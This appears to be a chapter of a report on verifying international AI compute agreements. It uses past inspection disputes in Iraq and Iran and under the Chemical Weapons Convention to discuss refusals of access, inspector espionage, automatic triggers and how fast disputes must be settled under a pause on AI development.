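A chip supplier can hold back the next shipment if a host turns its inspectors away. Under a mutual inspection agreement, the obvious retaliation is for the other government to close its own sites, which leaves both governments knowing less about each other's facilities. Negotiators therefore need to settle in advance what follows a refusal, and what a host may do if it catches an inspector spying.

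### Responses to a refusal

The inspecting party has four main options, which it can combine.

| Response | What the inspecting party gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accept other evidence | Some facts, without a confrontation | The host may have prepared the evidence |
| Refer the dispute to a joint commission | A forum and a deadline | Two equal members can deadlock |
| Treat the refusal as a breach | A clear rule that needs no proof of cheating | The state may be hiding unrelated secrets, and someone has to enforce the penalty |
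| Judge the state on all available information | An assessment that goes on without access | The only conclusion may be that nobody knows |

### Iraq's presidential sites in 1998

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. A new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked compliance together with the IAEA. Iraq kept both out of compounds it called presidential sites. By February 1998 the United States was treating the refusals as a breach and preparing to bomb Iraq.

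UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum that almost certainly averted the strikes, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Conflict Narrowly Averted in Iraq*. In the memorandum, reproduced in *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998), Iraq promised "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access", and UNSCOM undertook to respect Iraq's concerns about security, sovereignty and dignity. Eight presidential sites had special procedures, which Annan sent to the Security Council in *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998). The heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA decided when to enter, and at least two senior diplomats accompanied each team to observe whether everyone acted in good faith. Iraqi officials could comment on entry to a particular building but not veto it.

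About 71 inspectors and 20 diplomats visited all eight sites between 26 March and 2 April. The compounds had more than 1,000 buildings, according to Minnesota Daily's *U.N. inspector says no material on weapons found in palaces* (1998). The mission's report, included in Annan's *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998), describes Iraqi objections to aerial photography, satellite positioning equipment, sketches of buildings and checks of computers. The two sides settled these on the spot, usually in the inspectors' favour but without setting a precedent. When keys were missing, Iraqi officials were often willing to break down the doors.

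The inspectors found no weapons, and UNSCOM had not expected major discoveries. Charles Duelfer, who led the experts, pointed out that Iraq had had more than a month to prepare. The buildings outside Baghdad were largely empty, with no documents or computers. Iraqi officials said they had cleared them in case of a military strike. Nobody could tell what had been there before, and the two sides still disagreed about whether inspectors had a continuing right to return. Inter Press Service reported that, despite Iraq's cooperation at these sites, UNSCOM's chairman saw "virtually no progress in verifying disarmament" over the previous six months.

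Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM later that year. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and UN inspectors did not return until November 2002. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led survey found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq's refusals had therefore been poor evidence that it was hiding weapons. Military computing halls will hold many legitimate secrets too, so inspectors should be slow to infer a forbidden training run from a refusal.

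### Parchin in 2015

Parchin is a military complex near Tehran. The IAEA suspected that Iran had built a chamber there for explosive tests useful in designing a nuclear weapon, and in early 2012 it asked to see the building. Iran refused for more than three years. Meanwhile, satellite images showed workers demolishing structures, removing soil and laying asphalt nearby.

The IAEA and Iran agreed on a confidential arrangement for Parchin in July 2015, alongside the nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. Iranian technicians took the samples from the building themselves while the agency monitored them. The IAEA's director general and his head of safeguards then briefly entered the building in September. They saw signs of recent renovation but no explosives chamber.

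The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The agency rejected Iran's explanation that the building had stored chemicals for explosives, and concluded that the alterations had seriously undermined its work. It never established whether the tests had taken place. Its board closed the investigation that December, which helped allow the nuclear deal to take effect.

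A government that closes a military computing hall to inspectors could offer a similar substitute, such as job logs that its own staff extract while inspectors watch by video. Such evidence proves little if the host has had years to prepare it, so inspectors would need to choose the racks and dates themselves and receive the records within days. If the operator had already sent out daily hashes of the logs, inspectors could detect any later alteration.

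The 2015 deal also set a timetable for disputes over access. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to resolve the agency's concern. If they failed, an eight-member joint commission had seven days to advise on a solution, which needed at least five votes. Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China. The IAEA never publicly invoked the procedure, so it's unclear whether Iran would have obeyed such a vote.

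A commission with one American and one Chinese side would have no majority to break a deadlock. In 1983 the United States detected a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The two governments had a joint commission for such questions, but the Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989. Either side can also refuse to meet, as Russia did when it called off a New START commission meeting in November 2022, during its halt to inspections.

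### Iran's closed sites since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. As the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and would explain them later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further.

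Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law that July. In September it signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all its declared sites, including the bombed ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, it took no steps to carry out the agreement and terminated it on 20 November 2025, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticizing Iran. Inspectors have seen very little since. FDD's *To Police Any New Nuclear Deal, IAEA Access Is Needed* (2026), by a Washington institute that wants more pressure on Tehran, lists visits since the 2025 war to the Bushehr nuclear power complex and four facilities in Tehran. The bombed sites were still closed to inspectors on 19 November 2026, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026).

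The IAEA can no longer give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It also doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has, or exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is.

Iran argues that the United States has access to inspectors' information and could use it to choose targets, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* from the Iranian news agency ABNA. Iran's nuclear chief said in late November that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The main enrichment plants were public knowledge long before the attacks, so nobody needed a leak to find them. But an inspection now would show what had survived and where the uranium was, which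 an attacker would want to know. A country whose data centres a rival had just bombed would have the same objection.

The IAEA has most recently proposed "incremental steps" towards inspectors' return to Iran, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. At damaged computing sites, inspectors might likewise begin with the halls that were not attacked.

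The board has also treated Iran as in breach, though slowly. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes, it found Iran in non-compliance over older questions about uranium traces at undeclared sites. The agency's statute requires the board to report such a finding to the UN Security Council, but the board delayed doing so to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026). On 9 September 2026, it voted to report Iran, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions.

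Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, considers concrete action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be even harder to enforce there, because each could veto any measure against itself. The penalty would have to be one the other side could impose alone, such as suspending its own obligations.

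### Judging the whole country

The IAEA can still assess a country that refuses access. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how, about once a year, the agency's analysts compare what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and any other information, including news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. A false declaration escapes notice only if it agrees with all three.

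For AI compute, the state could supply hardware inventories, inspectors could add chip counts and meter readings, and analysts could gather satellite images, shipping records and job advertisements. Krawec thinks a public database of open sources would be the easiest part to build, because it wouldn't need any government's consent. She rates mandatory hardware inventories as much less feasible for now, because no international body can demand them.

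Iran also shows the limits of such an assessment without access. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it could not tell from the images what the vehicles carried. The agency has since reported that it cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use, which is weaker than an accusation of diversion. Analysts without access to a military computing hall would have to make a similarly limited report, that they cannot confirm it is being used as declared.

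### Challenge inspections that nobody requested

No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, although several governments have accused others of violations. A request could expose the accuser's intelligence or prompt a retaliatory request, and an inspection that found nothing could appear to clear a guilty state. Governments have also had less confrontational options, such as asking for clarification or inviting OPCW experts to investigate an attack on their own territory.

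Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states do not request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. Syria had such a patron in Russia, which protected it during years of chemical attacks. Under the OPCW's voting rule, Russia could not have blocked a challenge inspection alone. Its protection mattered more afterwards, when the Security Council had to decide on penalties. Governments may leave a procedure unused, even if it is hard to block, when they expect no consequences to follow.

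### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. A global network would monitor power grids, chip exports, cloud services and data that companies volunteer. This would remove much of the diplomatic strain of requesting an inspection, and no state would have to expose its spies. The proposal leaves open how to set the triggers and does not discuss false alarms.

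Suppose a country has 500 monitored sites and one is cheating. The system checks every site monthly, and each check of the cheating site has a 90% chance of detecting it. If the system wrongly flags 1% of the honest sites each month, it will produce about five false alarms a month, and only about 15% of its alarms will be real. The table also uses the invented figure from earlier, a 1% chance per visit that inspectors learn a valuable secret.

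| Honest sites wrongly flagged each month | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Yearly risk of losing the secret through false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 15% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 64% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 0.6 | 95% | 0.6% |

A government would be unlikely to accept 60 unnecessary visits a year to sites that included military ones. It might also set off alarms deliberately to exhaust the inspectors. A better design would first send the operator an automatic question and require an inspection only if the records did not explain the anomaly within a day or two. If records explained nine in ten false alarms, the unnecessary visits in the first row would fall from 60 a year to six.

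The network would also have gaps at defence sites that generate their own power, such as the Army's planned data centres. Even after a trigger starts an inspection, the host can still refuse to let inspectors in.

### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

During the 1998 visits to the presidential sites, Iraqi officials raised concerns about the confidentiality of the information inspectors were collecting. The inspectors replied that it was totally safe with UNSCOM. Within a year, newspaper reports showed that the Iraqis' concerns were justified.

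UNSCOM had no intelligence service and relied on governments for aerial photographs, tips and specialists. From 1996 its inspectors used radio scanners to listen to Iraqi security units they suspected of moving banned material to evade inspection. The United States took over this eavesdropping in 1998. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned that August, complained that UNSCOM had lost control of the operation.

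In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported a separate operation that American intelligence had hidden from UNSCOM's leaders. Technicians had installed a radio relay for the inspectors' remote cameras, with concealed antennas that picked up Iraqi military communications. The scanners had served the search for weapons, but this operation used the inspectors as cover for ordinary espionage.

The December 1998 bombing of Iraq hit buildings of the security organisations that guarded Saddam Hussein, and critics concluded that inspections had helped select the targets. The public record does not establish how much they helped. A year later, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. The new body's head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to trade information for it.

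### Safeguards against misconduct

Vetting can keep known intelligence officers off a team. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may reject inspectors in advance, but not after another state has requested a challenge inspection, so it cannot use objections to delay the inspection. Vetting is less useful when rivals inspect each other, because even an honest American inspector would report to Washington.

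Equipment checks have to cover permanent installations and repairs as well as hand luggage, since the relay in Iraq was installed openly but had a hidden function. Inspectors could bring ten identical meters and let the host take apart any two. If the inspecting party had rigged one meter, the host would have a 20% chance of picking it. If it had rigged five, the host would have a 78% chance of picking at least one. The check works only if the host can recognise a rigged meter, which is doubtful for complex electronics.

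Limits on data reduce what a dishonest inspector can pass on. A team counting chips needs serial numbers and rack positions, but not the coordinates of every cooling unit. Detailed records could stay at the site in a room with two locks, one for each side. The parties could destroy the records after an agreed period, but then no one could re-examine them if a new suspicion arose.

Penalties for leaks work best against individuals. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The director-general can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. None of this would deter a government that had ordered its inspectors to spy, because the government would not punish them for obeying. An agreement could instead take away some of that government's visits for the year.

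The host should be able to remove a suspected inspector or device at once, but the inspection should continue with a replacement. Otherwise the host could easily keep everyone out by accusing inspectors of spying. Both sides could seal the suspect device and examine it together, though a bilateral agreement would still need a neutral expert to settle any disagreement about what they found.

### How fast a dispute must be settled

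The 100-megawatt hall of Blackwell chips described earlier can perform 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day. The table shows how much it could do during procedures of different lengths.

| Procedure | Length | Operations in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection, from notice to preliminary report, without travel home | 11.5 days | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Access dispute under the 2015 Iran deal | 24 days | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
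| US policy on blocked end-use checks, both stages | 120 days | 5.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Iran, from the non-compliance finding to the vote to report it | 454 days | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |

Only the chemical procedure would end before the hall could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A limit on individual runs therefore needs a dispute procedure that finishes within days.

Under an agreement to pause AI development, the leading country has longer to respond to cheating, but that time shrinks as the pause continues. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI while one is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. The gap in ability stays the same while both countries comply, but they keep adding chips, and their computing doubles every six months. A follower that cheats after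 one year therefore needs only 8.6 months, and one that cheats after two years needs 5.7 months.

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Suppose monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average, and the other country has *w* months to respond. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − *e*⁻ᵐʷ. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A cheat that gets caught ends up in the race, so honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

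2.5 ≥ 3.2*e*⁻ᵐʷ + 1.0(1 − *e*⁻ᵐʷ),

which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. So *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056, and *w* must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9, and cooperation is no longer worth its cost.

Cheaper monitoring and faster responses both extend cooperation. The table gives the last month in which it holds during a planned 36-month pause.

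| Monitoring cost | Immediate response | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

At half the cost, the model stops applying after month 31.8 because the pause would end before a cheater could catch up. Rivals that are more alike have less time. For example, a follower six months behind but with as much computing as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could not start at the original cost.

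Gan chose the values and costs behind these months for illustration, so they are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would catch only 32% of attempts in time, which a cautious government might consider far too few.

The model also leaves out the risk that inspections will expose secrets, which is the main objection to inspecting defence sites. If lost secrets added a quarter to the cost of each unit of monitoring, the required response time would rise to 8.6 months and cooperation would end around month 12. Information barriers could therefore prolong an agreement by protecting secrets, even if they saved no money.

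Governments could also gain time by stopping the disputed computing while they argue. MIRI's draft already requires owners to switch off chips that inspectors cannot adequately check. A narrower rule could let a host refuse entry to a military hall if it switched off the chips there within a day and kept them off until the two sides settled the dispute. A power meter outside the wall could confirm the shutdown. Defence ministries would resist losing a working system in a crisis, so they might need a small reserve of exempt chips for essential operations.
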